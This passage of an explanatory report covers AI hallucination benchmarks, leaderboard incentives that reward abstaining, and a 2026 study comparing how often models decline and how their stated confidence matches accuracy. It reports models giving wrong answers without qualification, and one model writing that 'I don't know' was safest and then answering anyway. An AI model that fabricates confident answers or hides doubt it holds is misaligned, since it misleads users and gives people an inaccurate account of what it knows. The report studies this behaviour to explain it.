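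Even a single model's fabrication rate can vary with its reasoning setting. Carbon's was 11% at Google's high setting and 4% at medium. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to arrive at an answer that looks good enough to give.

### A leaderboard that rewards restraint

When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for errors gives "models (and the labs training them)" a reason to attempt every question. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument. The firm has since applied this reasoning to its Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5% (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

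For a model with Carbon's results, answering one more question would raise the index only if the answer had more than about a 58% chance of being right. If a very knowledgeable model such as Fable 5.2 answered a question correctly instead of abstaining, its score would fall slightly, because the rise in its hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

If scores influence developers, restraint should have become more common after the test appeared. The Gemini 4 models fit this prediction, but OpenAI's rate rose from 81% for GPT-5, when the test launched, to 92% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol before falling with GPT-6 Astra. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that leaderboards changed how developers trained their models.

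### Stated confidence in answers already given

AA-Omniscience records what a model answers but not how confident it is. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured both in 14 models in August 2026. Their 3,000 questions were split equally among invented people and things, events after the model's training, obscure facts, and values the researchers had removed from a document. After each reply, they asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. They excluded any reply that used a separate reasoning stage.

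The table shows how often five of the models declined or hedged, how often they gave wrong answers without qualification, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy in their unqualified answers.

| | Declined or hedged | Wrong without qualification | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 11.1% | 42 points |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 16.0% | 14 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 39.4% | 74 points |
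| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 63.1% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 65.3% | 70 points |

Şenol and colleagues combine such measures into one score, but the separate figures are more useful here. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged about as often as the older GPT-4o mini, but its confidence gap was about half as large. About 12% of GPT-5.4-mini's unqualified answers were right, and the gap implies that its average stated confidence in them was at most 49%. Like Model D, it gave many answers that it rated as doubtful when asked how confident it was. Gemma 4 31B looks more like Model E. About 9% of its unqualified answers were right, but its average stated confidence in them was at least 65%.

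This comparison suggests that both explanations apply to released models, though to different ones. One weakness is that a small confidence gap is a sign of good calibration, not of good discrimination. Another is that the doubt may have arisen only when the researchers asked about confidence, after the model had answered.

Models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. The researchers told them to report 0 if they gave no answer. When models abstained, they reported 0 between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the model. Many reported 100 instead, and some gave values such as 95, apparently meaning that they were sure they should abstain.

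The program that sorted the replies also made errors. When two people classified a sample of 560, they found that the program's estimate of how often models declined or hedged was on average 14 percentage points too low. It had misclassified 23% of the declined or hedged replies as unqualified answers. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's low confidence may come from these replies. The errors also favoured Anthropic's Claude models, but Claude models still took the top four places when Şenol and colleagues used the human labels.

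### Gaps that models notice

Many of these models will decline to answer a question about a document when they can see that something is missing. Şenol and colleagues replaced one value in each document with the word "REDACTED" in brackets and asked for that value. In a matched set of 259 documents, the 14 models together declined or hedged 96.6% of the time. When the researchers restored the value, the models gave it correctly 99.2% of the time, so they were not refusing all such questions.

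The same models did much worse on invented people and things. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, had the best combined score of the 14 on the documents but came tenth on the invented subjects. Its scores imply that it declined or hedged on at least 68% of the document questions and at most 44% of those about invented subjects. A general tendency to answer would affect both kinds of question. The difference fits the monitoring explanation better, since a marked gap in a document is easier to detect than a gap in memory. But developers may also have rewarded models for saying that a document lacks an answer, and not for saying that they have no information about a person.

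A model that recognized a gap in its knowledge while answering and filled it anyway would be better evidence for the incentive explanation. DeepSeek-V3 came close when it wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then gave an answer, but the prompt left out information the problem needed, so the problem didn't test recall. Written doubt can also be a stylistic habit, as it was in the model trained on classical Chinese.

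The absence of written doubt is just as hard to interpret. A model may fabricate a date without expressing doubt because it has no internal signal that the date is invented, or because it has one that never affects the text. Orgad and colleagues' probes picked out correct answers that models had not given as their output, so reading a commercial model's reasoning can't rule out a hidden signal. Researchers would also need the model's activations, which few people outside the company that built it can access.
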